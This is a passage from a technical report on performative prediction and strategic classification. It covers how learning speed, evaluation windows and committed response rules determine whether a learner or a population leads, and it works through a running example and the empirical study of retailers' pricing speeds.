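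If the population also satisfies the second no-regret condition, both sides' average losses approach their values at the population-led outcome. The proof compares the actual history with an ideal one in which the learner always responds perfectly. The population's first action is the same in both, and if its later actions depend continuously on what it has seen, a nearly perfect response by the learner leads to a nearly identical next action, and so on through every epoch. In the ideal history, the no-regret condition directly implies that the population's average loss approaches its loss as leader. The result gives no rate of convergence because the assumption doesn't include one.

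In both theorems, the slow side judges each action after the other side has reacted, and the fast side does not look ahead. The fast side's lack of foresight matters too. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who both plan for the long run and each choose a learning algorithm, knowing that the other does the same. One player knows both sides' payoffs, and the other has only partial information. The paper proves that in some games, no equilibrium between algorithms gives the less informed player the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. If the informed player's moves would reveal enough for the other to take the lead, the informed player does better with an algorithm that reveals less.

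Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that earlier positive results depend on at least one side not being fully rational. The proactive learner above is an example of this. It starts without knowing the population's costs and learns to lead by watching how people respond. People who understood this might respond differently so that it learns something more favorable to them.

### When following is better

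A side might prefer to follow. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. Suppose spammers can use one of two wordings and a filter can block only one of them. If the provider commits first, the spammers use the other wording and everything gets through. If the spammers commit first, the provider blocks their wording and nothing does. In symbols, when R = −L,

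max over μ of (min over θ of L) ≤ min over θ of (max over μ of L).

The left side is the learner's loss when it follows, and the right side is its loss when it leads. They are equal exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists.

Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, so Zrnic and colleagues worked through two standard learning problems. The first is linear regression. Each person has a feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome equal to βx plus noise. The learner predicts θx. Everyone can shift x by μ, up to a limit of B, which raises the prediction if θ is positive but doesn't change the outcome. The learner's loss is half the squared error, and the population's loss is −μθ, the negative of the average rise in the prediction.

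Take β = 1 and B = 2. Apart from the noise, which nobody can avoid, the learner's loss is

½(1 − θ)² + ½(μθ)².

The first term is the loss from giving the feature the wrong weight, and the second is the loss from the errors the shift causes.

If the learner leads, people shift by the full 2 for any positive θ. The learner minimizes ½(1 − θ)² + 2θ², which gives θ = 0.2. This small weight limits the loss from people's shifts, but it makes little use of an informative feature.

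If the population leads, the learner's best response is θ = 1/(1 + μ²), so the population gets μ/(1 + μ²). This is highest at μ = 1, which is half the shift people could make. With a larger shift, the learner would put so little weight on the feature that the population would get less.

| Outcome | Shift μ | Weight θ | Learner's excess loss | Population's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
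| Learner-led | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Population-led | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Both sides do better when the population leads. The first two rows are identical because people shift by 2 whether θ is 0.2 or 0.5. Small changes in the weight don't affect how far people shift, so the learner gains nothing by anticipating their reaction. The improvement when the population leads comes entirely from people holding back. If B is 1 or less, they have no reason to hold back, and all three outcomes are the same.

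The example depends on the regression having no constant term. Since everyone shifts by the same amount, a learner that could subtract a constant from every prediction would cancel the shift completely, and its excess loss would be zero whoever led.

In the running game, by contrast, the learner's loss rises from 0.400 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.600 if the population leads. In both games, the population benefits from a higher θ, and near the Nash equilibrium a higher μ harms the learner. The games differ in how the learner reacts to a higher μ. The regression learner gives a manipulated feature less weight, so a population that anticipates this response manipulates less. In the running game, the assistant's developer supplies more of what users request, which leads users who anticipate it to ask for more. Whether a learner should welcome a population that leads therefore depends largely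 on whether its own response rewards the behavior that harms it.

### Logistic regression and the simulations

The second problem is logistic regression, in which the learner estimates the probability that a person's true label is positive. Only people with a negative label manipulate their features, again by up to B. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for any distribution of the original data, neither side does worse when the population leads.

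The argument has two steps. The learner-led outcome is again a Nash equilibrium, so a population that leads could choose the same behavior and get the same result, and it may find something better. For the learner, write (μ₁, θ₁) for the population-led outcome and θ₂ for the model it would choose as leader. Then

L(μ₁, θ₁) ≤ L(μ₁, θ₂) ≤ L(m(θ₂), θ₂).

The first inequality holds because θ₁ is the learner's best response to μ₁. The second holds because, for any model, the manipulation that is best for the population is worst for the learner. This second step fails in the running game, where users want reassurance and the amount they request is not the amount that would harm the learner most.

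The simulations show when the advantage is strict. Zrnic and colleagues drew 100 data points, fixed the share p of positive labels, and ran 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates each. The slow side always used the method of random alterations described above, and the fast side used gradient descent. With B = 2, both sides did clearly better when the population led than when the learner led if p was 0.1 or 0.5. When p was 0.9, or when B was 1, both orders gave the same outcome in the long run.

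A second set of simulations replaced the limit B with a penalty on manipulation, ½λμ², and used two features and epochs of 100 updates. With λ = 1, both sides again did better when the population led. With λ = 20, this advantage shrank, and at p = 0.9 it disappeared. The advantage is therefore largest when the penalty is small and many people have a reason to manipulate, which is also when restraint helps most. The simulated slow side was built to anticipate, so these runs are evidence about who benefits from leading, not about whether real people would lead.

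The claim that both sides gain is also narrower than it sounds, because the population's loss in the logistic example measures only how well people with negative labels succeed in raising their scores. It leaves out people with positive labels, who don't manipulate but are scored by the same model.

### What learner-led rules cost deserving people

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the *social burden* of a classifier as the average cost that people with a positive label would have to bear to be accepted. In its model, an institution accepts everyone whose apparent chance of a positive label is above some cutoff, and people can raise that apparent chance at a cost. The institution wants its decisions to be accurate after people have responded.

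They proved that the institution's accuracy rises with the cutoff up to the learner-led value and then falls, while the burden never falls as the cutoff rises. A cutoff of 0.5 would be best if nobody manipulated, and between there and the learner-led cutoff, every gain in accuracy adds to the burden. They also proved that the Nash equilibrium cutoffs form a range, with the learner-led cutoff at the top.

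An example invented for this report shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose that true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and that raising one's apparent chance by 0.1 costs 0.5. Anyone less than 0.2 below the cutoff will then raise their apparent chance to reach it.

| Cutoff | Who gets in | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores manipulation) | true chance above 0.3 | 71% | 0.21 |
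| 0.6 (lowest Nash cutoff) | true chance above 0.4 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 (learner-led) | true chance above 0.5 | 75% | 0.57 |

At the learner-led cutoff, the institution accepts exactly the people it would accept if nobody could manipulate, but many of them have to manipulate to get in. Moving there from the lowest Nash cutoff raises accuracy by one percentage point and the burden by more than half.

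The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues considered one group whose deserving members have less promising features and another for whom every change costs more. For either group, under mild conditions on costs, a higher cutoff widens the gap between its burden and everyone else's. They recommend that institutions choose a cutoff between the two extremes, and see the lower burden as a reason to prefer Nash equilibria to the learner-led one. They don't consider a population that leads.

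*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) found a similar conflict of interest in a model where many lenders and many borrowers copy whichever strategies have worked best. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers can leave their applications alone or pay to improve them, and bad borrowers can fake theirs cheaply or improve at a higher cost.

With the baseline settings and enough good borrowers, the process ends in one of two states. In one, lenders are strict, good borrowers pay to improve, and bad borrowers fake without success. In the other, lenders are moderate, good borrowers pay nothing, and bad borrowers fake successfully. In a case with 85% good borrowers, the lenders' payoff per applicant is 17 if they are strict and 9.5 if they are moderate. Good borrowers get 45 under strict lenders and 50 under moderate ones, while bad borrowers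 get −1 under strict lenders and 49 under moderate ones.

Couto and colleagues then made lenders adapt five times as fast as borrowers instead of at the same speed. The share of starting points that led to the moderate state, which is worse for lenders, rose from 30% to 52%. They note that this doesn't entirely fit with Zrnic and colleagues' finding that a faster learner could benefit both sides, and suggest that having many competing lenders may explain the difference.

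Anticipation is another likely explanation. Borrowers and lenders in this model copy what is working now, and neither group considers how the other will react. As the previous section showed, speed can't move the equilibria of myopic players, but it can affect which one they reach. Couto and colleagues report the same equilibria at every speed, but the number of paths leading to each one changes. So when lenders adapt faster, the two groups more often reach an equilibrium that suits borrowers, but neither group becomes the leader.

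### If both sides can choose their speed

Zrnic and colleagues let only the learner choose its speed. They point out that if the population could choose too, the two sides would first compete over who leads. If both wanted to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, and they might end up not interacting at all.

Economists have studied a similar contest between firms since *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1988). In the paper's best-known version of the game, each firm first announces whether it will act early or late, and must then keep to that choice. If both choose the same time, they act simultaneously and reach the Nash equilibrium; otherwise, the early firm leads. Acting early corresponds to updating slowly, since in both cases one side commits to an action that the other can respond to.

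For the running game, the four combinations are as follows, with the learner's loss first and the population's cost second:

| | Population early | Population late |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner early** | Nash: 0.400, −0.889 | Learner-led: 0.395, −0.845 |
| **Learner late** | Population-led: 0.600, −1.000 | Nash: 0.400, −0.889 |

Choosing early is better for both the learner and the population, whatever the other does, so both choose early and neither leads. They end at the Nash equilibrium, which is a less drastic outcome than no interaction at all. The outcomes differ partly because this game has only two dates, whereas there is no limit on how slowly a side can update. In practice, a learner that keeps waiting is also left using an outdated model.

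In the regression example, the learner and the population have no conflict over who leads. If the population acts early, the learner's excess loss is 0.25 if it waits and 0.40 if it doesn't. If the population acts late, the learner's excess loss is 0.40 either way. Waiting is therefore never worse for the learner, and by the same reasoning acting early is never worse for the population. The sensible outcome is that the population leads and the learner follows.

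Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, worked out the general pattern for games with a single Nash equilibrium and a single Stackelberg equilibrium for each leader. The pattern depends on whether the two sides affect each other in the same direction, with more of either side's action helping the other or more of either's harming it, and on whether each side's best response rises or falls as the other does more.

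| | Both best responses rise | Both fall | One rises, one falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same direction** | Either side may lead | Nobody leads | The side whose response falls leads |
| **Opposite directions** | Nobody leads | Either side may lead | The side whose response rises leads |

The running game belongs in the bottom left cell because supply helps users, demand harms the learner, and each side does more when the other does. The regression example belongs in the bottom right cell if manipulation has a cost like the one in the second set of simulations. People then manipulate more when the learner gives the feature more weight, but the learner gives it less weight when they manipulate more. So the population should lead, as it did in the version with a fixed limit.

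Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, gave a counterexample to Hamilton and Slutsky's original analysis. These predictions require not only that best responses always rise or always fall, but also that each side's payoff move in one direction as the other side's action increases. The running game doesn't meet the second condition, because extra demand lowers the learner's loss when supply exceeds demand by more than 0.3. The general pattern therefore doesn't strictly cover this game, and the prediction that nobody leads comes from comparing the four outcomes directly.

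People may not follow the theory either. In the laboratory study *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, subjects played firms that each announced a production period and then produced in the announced order. Hamilton and Slutsky's model predicts that both firms will choose the first period, but a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second.

Work on pricing software gives another reason to doubt that both sides will always slow down. When competing firms set prices, each gains if the other charges more, and each raises its price when the other does. This is the top left cell, where either may lead. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models how often such firms update their prices. In its model, the faster firm charges less and earns more than the slower one, and each firm has an incentive to update either more or less often than its rival. In equilibrium the two speeds differ, so one firm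 accepts being slower and earning less than its rival.

A firm may have a reason to avoid learning too fast even when speed doesn't change the final outcome. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) describes two firms whose algorithms can charge a high or a low price. Both firms earn 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the firm with the low price earns 9 and the other earns −3. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges, so both algorithms learn to charge it at any positive learning rate.

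But the less often one firm charges the high price, the faster the other's algorithm shifts to the low price. In the paper's example, both algorithms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, the second firm's learning rate is 1, and future profits are discounted at a rate of 1. Solving the equations gives the first firm a total discounted profit of about 2.07 if its algorithm switches to the low price immediately, 2.52 if it learns at the same rate as its rival, and 2.18 if it hardly learns at all. A moderate speed is best here because it prolongs the period in which both firms often charge the high price, while still allowing the first firm to cut its own price during that period.

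## What happens when people respond slowly or at different speeds?

If people respond slowly, the outcome for a learner designed to lead depends on its *evaluation window*, the time between deploying a model and measuring how well it did. If the window is short, most of the response comes after the measurement, and the learner settles near the Nash equilibrium even though it anticipates people's reactions. A longer window moves it towards the learner-led outcome.

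### Populations with a memory

The distribution map D(θ) can't describe a slow population, because it gives the data that follow a model regardless of what people were doing before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced it with a *transition map*:

new data = Tr(old data; θ)

The same model can now produce different data depending on the state in which it finds people, so they call this setting *stateful*. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the old behavior gives way to the response to the current model in every round. With a share of one tenth, demand in the running game changes as follows:

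new μ = 0.9 × old μ + 0.1 × (1 + 0.25θ)

If the learner keeps θ fixed and people's reactions are not too erratic, the distribution of the data eventually stops changing. Brown and colleagues call this final distribution the *fixed point distribution* of θ. A model and its fixed point distribution form a *stable pair* if the model is the best fit to that distribution. The *optimal* model is the one with the lowest loss on its own fixed point distribution.

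In the running game, long-run demand is 1 + 0.25θ no matter how slowly users respond. The stable pair is therefore still the Nash equilibrium, with supply and demand both at 1.333, and the optimal supply is still 1.2. However, the speed of users' responses affects which of these two points a learner finds.

A myopic learner still finds the stable pair. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining every round leads to a stable pair if people react weakly enough, and that waiting for people to settle before each retraining generally takes longer. In the running game, a learner that retrains every round needs 60 rounds. If it instead waits 44 rounds each time for users to complete 99% of their reaction, it needs only four retrainings, but these take 176 rounds.

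Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a more general result that needs no assumption about how people respond. For any no-regret learner, the mixture that picks one of its past models at random becomes stable as the learner's average regret shrinks, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The result also holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. But it uses ordinary regret, which compares models on the same data, so a no-regret learner doesn't become a leader just because its population responds slowly.

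Slow responses can also hide how strongly people eventually react. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next round's data are 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current data. With ε = 0.6, raising θ by one unit raises the data by 0.6 in the first round but by 1.5 in the long run. Retraining never settles, though it would if the effect stayed at 0.6.

### How the window sets the outcome

Now suppose the learner anticipates. It tries slightly different levels of supply, waits k rounds after each change, and moves towards the level with the lower loss. If demand starts at μ₀, then after k rounds it is

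μ = 0.9ᵏμ₀ + (1 − 0.9ᵏ)(1 + 0.25θ).

The learner therefore sees demand change by

s = 0.25(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

for each extra unit of supply, whereas the full change is 0.25. It stops moving when the slope of its loss, as it measures it, is zero:

(θ − μ) + (μ − θ + 0.3)s = 0.

Write g for the shortfall μ − θ. The condition becomes g = 0.3s/(1 − s). By the time the learner stops moving, users have also finished adjusting, so μ = 1 + 0.25θ and g = 1 − 0.75θ. Putting the two together gives

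θ = (1 − g)/0.75.

With a window of one round, s is 0.025, g is 0.0077 and θ is 1.323. Longer windows give the following results:

| Rounds before measuring | Share of reaction seen | Slope seen | Supply settles at | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.333 | 0.4000 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.025 | 1.323 | 0.3993 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.102 | 1.288 | 0.3972 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.163 | 1.256 | 0.3959 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.225 | 1.217 | 0.3951 |
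| No limit | 100% | 0.250 | 1.200 | 0.3950 |

When the learner cuts supply, supply immediately falls short of demand, but demand falls only gradually in response. A learner that measures the effect after one round includes all the harm from the shortfall but only a tenth of the benefit from lower demand, so it makes only a very small cut.

The last column shows that an imperfect window may be good enough. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a learner that observes 65% of the reaction gets 83% of the gain from leading.

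The calculation assumes that the learner varies its supply at random, so that any leftover reaction to one trial averages out over later ones. If the learner instead alternated between a higher and a lower supply, each trial would begin while users were still adjusting to the opposite one. With a window of one round, the learner would then measure only about half as much of the reaction as it would with random variation.

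When people respond slowly, all methods that compare nearby deployments capture only the part of the reaction that has already happened. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a recent method of this kind. It calculates the loss on current data directly and estimates the effect of the population's reaction from the differences between nearby deployments, so it doesn't need to model how people respond.

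### How long is long enough?

*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies populations that follow the same kind of rule as the users above. After each step, a share λ of the old behavior remains, and the response to the current decision replaces the rest. In the running game, λ is 0.9. The paper's learner holds each decision for n steps before updating. If people's eventual response to each decision is known, the learner's estimate of their reaction includes the factor 1 − λⁿ, as s does above.

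They proved that such a learner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum if the long-run loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps grows like 1/ε, where ε is the target squared distance from the optimum. A learner that can only measure its loss needs on the order of d²/ε² steps, where d is the number of quantities it chooses.

The windows have to get longer as the learner's steps get smaller, but only logarithmically. In the running game, each additional 22 rounds cuts the unseen share of the reaction by a factor of ten. For the learner that only measures its loss, the formula implies that the window in epoch 10,000 should be about 22 rounds longer than in epoch 100. Lengthening the windows this way avoids the problem with the fixed-length epochs of Zrnic and colleagues, where the learner never observes the last part of the reaction.

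Ray and colleagues tested both methods in simulations based on SFpark, a San Francisco pilot project that adjusted parking prices to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block of Beach Street, they estimated that an extra dollar per hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 15 percentage points, and that λ is about 0.959 per week. At that rate, only 28% of the eventual change in occupancy happens within eight weeks, roughly how long SFpark kept each price. Reaching 90% would take 55 weeks.

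Even so, eight-week windows brought the simulated price close to the optimum, probably because the simulated city was aiming for 70% occupancy, which it could reach almost exactly. A city that underestimates the effect of prices still knows whether to raise or lower them, and it has little reason to stop before occupancy reaches 70%. In the running game, the learner has to weigh a worse fit against lower demand, so it stops in the wrong place if it misjudges the size of the reaction.

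The method that only measures losses did better in these simulations when it changed prices more often. It learns from random trials, and longer windows allow fewer trials over a fixed period of about two years.

### Estimating the reaction without waiting for it

A long enough window is impractical in some settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants could take years to work out their best response to a new model. They know of no solution when people take that long and the learner has to rely on real data.

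Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, offer a partial one. Their learner predicts the long-run reaction from the first few steps of it. It needs two numbers: a, the effect of an extra unit of θ on people's behavior in the next round, and b, the share of any difference in current behavior that carries over to the next round. If the learner raises θ by one unit and keeps it there, behavior changes by a after one round, by a + ab after two, by a + ab + ab² after three, and eventually by

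a/(1 − b).

In the running game, this is 0.025/(1 − 0.9) = 0.25, the full reaction.

The learner can estimate a and b by comparing recent rounds. Suppose that it starts at the Nash equilibrium, supplies 1.2 for two rounds, and then supplies 1.3:

| Supply | Demand before | Demand after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3333 | 1.3300 |
| 1.2 | 1.3300 | 1.3270 |
| 1.3 | 1.3270 | 1.3268 |

Supply is the same in the first two rounds. Demand before differs by 0.0033 between them and demand after by 0.0030, so b = 0.9. Between the second and third rounds, demand before fell by 0.0030, which on its own would have lowered demand after by 0.0027. Demand after fell by only 0.0002, so the extra 0.1 of supply must have raised it by 0.0025, which gives a = 0.025. The learner has found the long-run slope after three rounds, before most of the reaction has happened.

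The method magnifies errors when people respond slowly. If the learner estimated b as 0.92 instead of 0.9, it would put the long-run slope at 0.31, and if it estimated 0.88, it would put the slope at 0.21. An error of about 2% in b thus becomes an error of 17–25% in the long-run slope. The differences in the table are also so small that noise could easily hide them in practice.

The main theorem of Izzo and colleagues guarantees that at some point in T deployments, the squared slope of the long-run loss falls to about T^(−1/5) + e^(1/5), ignoring constants and logarithms, where e is the error in measuring the population. To halve this bound, the learner needs both 32 times as many deployments and 1/32 of the measurement error.

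The method did better in their experiments than this might suggest. In one, it took 64 rounds for 99% of the effect of people's earlier behavior to disappear, yet the method came close to the optimum in 50 deployments. Methods that had to wait for people to settle did much worse. In a simulation of spam filtering, the method found the optimum in six deployments, while ordinary gradient descent, which ignores how people react, ended at a stable point with a loss about 10% higher.

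The spam simulation also gives a reason for people to respond gradually. Each spammer has one cost for moving away from the message they originally wanted to send and another for changing their current message. The second cost makes it best to change a little at a time. Users in the running game would do the same if each change in demand added ½ × 9 × (change)² to their cost. They would then minimize their total cost in each round by closing exactly a tenth of the gap.

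Models with many parameters are also a problem, because if the model and the population are each described by d numbers, the learner has to compare at least 2d recent deployments. Izzo and colleagues argue that people usually respond to something much simpler than the individual parameters, such as their credit score. A learner that knows what people respond to has far fewer slopes to estimate.

### Groups that adapt at different speeds

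People don't all learn about a new model at the same time. Brown and colleagues consider a population in which one group responds to the current model, a second to the previous one, a third to the one before that, and so on. Retraining every round and waiting for every group to catch up both lead to the same stable model, under the same condition on how strongly people react.

Faster groups can still do better before the model settles. In a simulation with three groups, each a copy of the same 18,357 loan applicants, the fastest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. The gap then closed because the model had almost stopped changing. Brown and colleagues expected that waiting for every group to catch up would be fairer, but it reduced the gap only to 2.09%, and they saw no clear advantage to either waiting or not waiting.

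Mixed speeds also affect a learner that is trying to lead. Suppose half of the users in the running game respond fully within one round, while the others still close a tenth of the gap each round. A one-round window then captures 55% of the total reaction, and the learner settles at a supply of 1.270 instead of 1.323. The rest of the reaction comes from the slow half, so capturing 90% still takes 16 rounds, compared with 22 if everybody is slow.

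A mixed population can also mislead a learner that uses Izzo and colleagues' shortcut but tracks only average demand. Suppose the learner cuts supply from 1.333 to 1.2. Average demand falls from 1.3333 to 1.3150 in the first round, when the fast users respond, and then only to 1.3135 in the second. The reaction seems nearly over, so the method gives a long-run slope of 0.15 when the true value is 0.25. To get the right answer, the learner would have to measure the two groups separately.

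### Updating quickly but looking ahead

A learner that updates often doesn't have to be short-sighted. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied how the speed of deployment and the length of the learner's horizon affect its predictions. In their model, an event happens with probability ½ + p, and the learner announces a probability of ½ + θ. People then react, and the next value of p is

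αθ + (1 − |α|)s,

where s is the value it would have had if predictions had no effect. A positive α makes predictions partly self-fulfilling, as when a drug works better because patients expect it to. A negative α makes them partly self-defeating, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicts that it will be clear.

The learner's average squared error is

(θ − p)² + ¼ − p².

The first term is zero if the prediction is right. The rest gets smaller as p moves away from zero, so the learner can reduce its error by making the event more certain, as in the coin-tossing example in the first section.

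Under *slow deployment*, people have already reacted to a model when the learner measures its error. With α = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a learner that makes only one prediction does best with θ = 0.267, which makes p = 0.213. It announces a probability of 76.7% when the true probability is 71.3%. Announcing 70% would have made the prediction exactly right but raised its average squared error from 0.207 to 0.210.

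Under *rapid deployment*, the learner measures its error before people react. If p starts at 0.2, a learner that makes only one prediction chooses θ = 0.2, which is correct. It can't gain by exaggerating because the reaction comes too late to affect its score.

This changes once there is a second period. If the learner weights the second period's error 90% as heavily as the first's, it starts by predicting 0.237, although p is still 0.2. That high prediction raises p to 0.207, and the learner then predicts 0.207 because there is no later period left to influence.

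If the process continues forever, people's past behavior has no lasting effect, and each period is again weighted at 90% of the one before, the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues give a long-run prediction of 0.258 and an outcome of 0.212. As that weight approaches 100%, the prediction approaches 0.267 and the outcome 0.213, the same values as for the slow learner. So a patient learner that updates rapidly steers almost exactly as much as a slow one. Updating quickly removes the incentive to steer only if the learner also ignores its later losses.

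Tsoy and colleagues show that rapid updates can also make p swing back and forth forever between two values if feedback is strong and negative. Suppose α is −0.8 and an app predicts which of two equally good roads will be less busy. The app announces that road A is certain to be less busy. Drivers switch to A, and in the next period there is a 90% chance that B is less busy. The app then announces B, drivers switch back, and the cycle repeats.

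In this example, the swings reduce the app's future errors, so an app designed to reduce those errors could produce swings even if it anticipates its effect on drivers. Each announcement makes the next period's traffic easier to predict, and the average squared error falls to 0.10, compared with 0.25 if the app always gave both roads an equal chance. Under slow deployment, drivers would have reacted by the time the app measured its error. Confident announcements would then usually be wrong, and the app would minimize its error by giving both roads an equal chance.

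These formulas assume that the learner knows how people will react. In one simulation of slow deployment, a learner that didn't know this made extreme predictions at random for the first four rounds, used the results to estimate how people react, and soon settled near the values the formulas give.

### Waiting for data and waiting for people

A learner may also wait simply to collect more data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares *greedy deployment*, which releases a new model after every data point, with *lazy deployment*, which makes many updates privately before releasing the result. The paper assumes that people respond fully as soon as a new model is released, so lazy deployment gives the learner more data but not a more complete reaction.

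Both methods end at the stable point because both treat the data as given, but they reach it at different speeds. In simulations, greedy deployment did better when people reacted weakly, and lazy deployment did better when they reacted strongly. When people react strongly, each release changes the data considerably, so it helps to base the release on more than one noisy data point. Lazy deployment can also require far fewer releases, which matters if each one is expensive or forces users to adapt.

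A company that releases models less often, but uses the extra time only to fit each one more precisely, still ends at the Nash equilibrium. To lead, it has to use that time to find out how its own model changed the data.

That is harder if people's behavior is also changing for unrelated reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies such populations and shows that greedy and lazy deployment can both keep up with the moving stable point if that point's movement dies away quickly enough. A learner meant to lead must also distinguish outside changes from the reaction to its model, and a longer window can make this harder.

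Suppose the learner in the running game cuts supply by 0.1 and waits 22 rounds, during which the cut lowers demand by 0.0225. If demand is also rising by 0.001 per round for some other reason, that adds 0.022 over the same period and cancels almost all of the effect. The learner would estimate that supply hardly affects demand and go back to matching whatever users ask for. It could avoid this mistake by raising and lowering supply at random and averaging over many trials, but each trial would take another 22 rounds.

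## Can the faster side lead after all?

A faster side can lead if it commits to a *response rule*, a fixed rule for how it will answer each action of the other side. In the previous sections, the fast side followed because it always gave its best response, and a slow side that anticipated this could take advantage of it. But a fast learner could instead respond in ways that make some requests unattractive to users. If users learn the rule and expect the learner to keep to it, they will choose their requests with the rule in mind, so the learner leads by choosing the rule.

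### Committing to a rule

Game theorists call this a *reverse Stackelberg game*. In *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I*, Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) describe a leader who announces its decision as a function of the follower's before the follower decides. They give road tolls and electricity prices as applications. For example, a road authority could announce how the toll will depend on traffic before drivers choose their routes. In the second part of their survey, Groot and colleagues point out that an ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case where the function is constant.

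Suppose the learner in the running game commits to the rule θ = 3 − 5μ, so that it supplies less when users ask for more. Putting this in place of θ in the users' cost gives

½μ² − μ − 0.25μ(3 − 5μ) = 1.75μ² − 1.75μ,

which is lowest at μ = 0.5. The learner then supplies 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, exactly what users ask for. Its loss is 0.15, compared with 0.395 when it led by choosing a fixed level of supply. The users' cost rises from −0.845 to −0.44.

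The rule works better than a fixed supply because a learner with a fixed supply can lower demand only by giving users less than they ask for, and it pays for that misfit. With the rule, there is a misfit only if users ask for something other than 0.5, and they have no reason to. The following table compares four rules, assuming that users know which one the learner has chosen:

| Learner's rule | Demand μ | Supply θ | Learner's loss L | Population's cost R |
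|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = μ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.600 | −1.000 |
| θ = 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.395 | −0.845 |
| θ = 2 − μ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.300 | −0.750 |
| θ = 3 − 5μ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.150 | −0.438 |

The rule θ = μ is the learner's best response, and it produces the population-led outcome. A fast learner that always matches demand is therefore also following a response rule, the worst of the four for the learner.

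The last rule relies on a harsh threat. If users asked for 1, supply would be −2, which might mean that the assistant unsettles people who want reassurance. If supply can't go below zero, the threat fails, because users can ask for 1, get nothing, and have a loss of −0.5, which is lower than the −0.44 they get by complying. The learner could instead supply 0.6 if users ask for exactly 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Users then have a loss of −0.51 if they comply and at best −0.5 if they don't. The learner's loss is 0.18, still less than half its loss with the best fixed supply.

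### Why users have to believe the rule

Suppose the learner has announced θ = 3 − 5μ, but users ask for 1 anyway. The learner's loss is 4.8 if it keeps to its rule, but only 0.3 if it gives in and supplies 1. Users who expect it to give in will ignore the rule and ask for 2, and the population leads again. The learner therefore needs something that stops it from giving in, such as software that is hard to change or a reputation it would lose by giving in.

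A side therefore has two speeds, one for changing its action and one for changing its rule. An assistant might adjust its replies within the hour under a rule that its developer revises once a year. The quick adjustments let users feel the consequences of what they ask for, while the slow revisions give them time to learn the rule and a reason to expect it to last. As in the first section, a side can lead with a choice that stands for a long time, but here that choice is a rule.

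Users also have to notice that supply depends on their requests. The rule θ = 3 − 5μ works well when they anticipate this, but if they are myopic and treat supply as fixed, it takes them to μ = 0.78 and supply to −0.89. The learner's loss is then 1.62, four times its value at the Nash equilibrium.

### Fast and slow online retailers

Online retailers differ greatly in how fast they update their prices. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected 3.6 million hourly prices of allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which.

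| Retailer | How often it can change prices | Average price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Daily | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the 72 hours after retailer D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B did so 34% more often.

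In the model that Brown and MacKay use to explain these prices, the slow retailers act as leaders. A retailer that updates on Sunday knows that its price will stand for a week while faster rivals adjust to it. If it raises its price, their best response is to raise theirs too, though they still undercut it. The slow retailer therefore loses fewer customers than it would if rival prices stayed the same, which makes a higher price worthwhile. Since the rivals also charge more, all prices end up above the Nash level.

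Brown and MacKay fitted the model to their data and estimated that average prices were 5% higher, profits were 10% higher, and consumers were 4% worse off than if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously. The comparison is simulated because nobody observed the same market with equal speeds. Shipping and distribution costs explain little of the price gap between retailers, but Brown and MacKay acknowledge that differences in demand may explain some of it.

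The slow retailers' lead was also incomplete. The fast retailers usually took two or three days to react, so a slow retailer's Sunday price competed with adjusted rival prices for only about 57–71% of the week. In the model, a slow firm weights its rivals' reaction by this share, and prices settle between the Nash and Stackelberg levels.

The fast firm in this model remains a follower even if it has an automatic response rule. It chooses a new rule each time the slow firm sets a new price, so the slow firm has no earlier commitment to respond to. Once the slow firm has chosen a price, the fast firm can do no better than its best response to that price, so it might as well make that its rule.

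### How a fast seller can coerce a slow one

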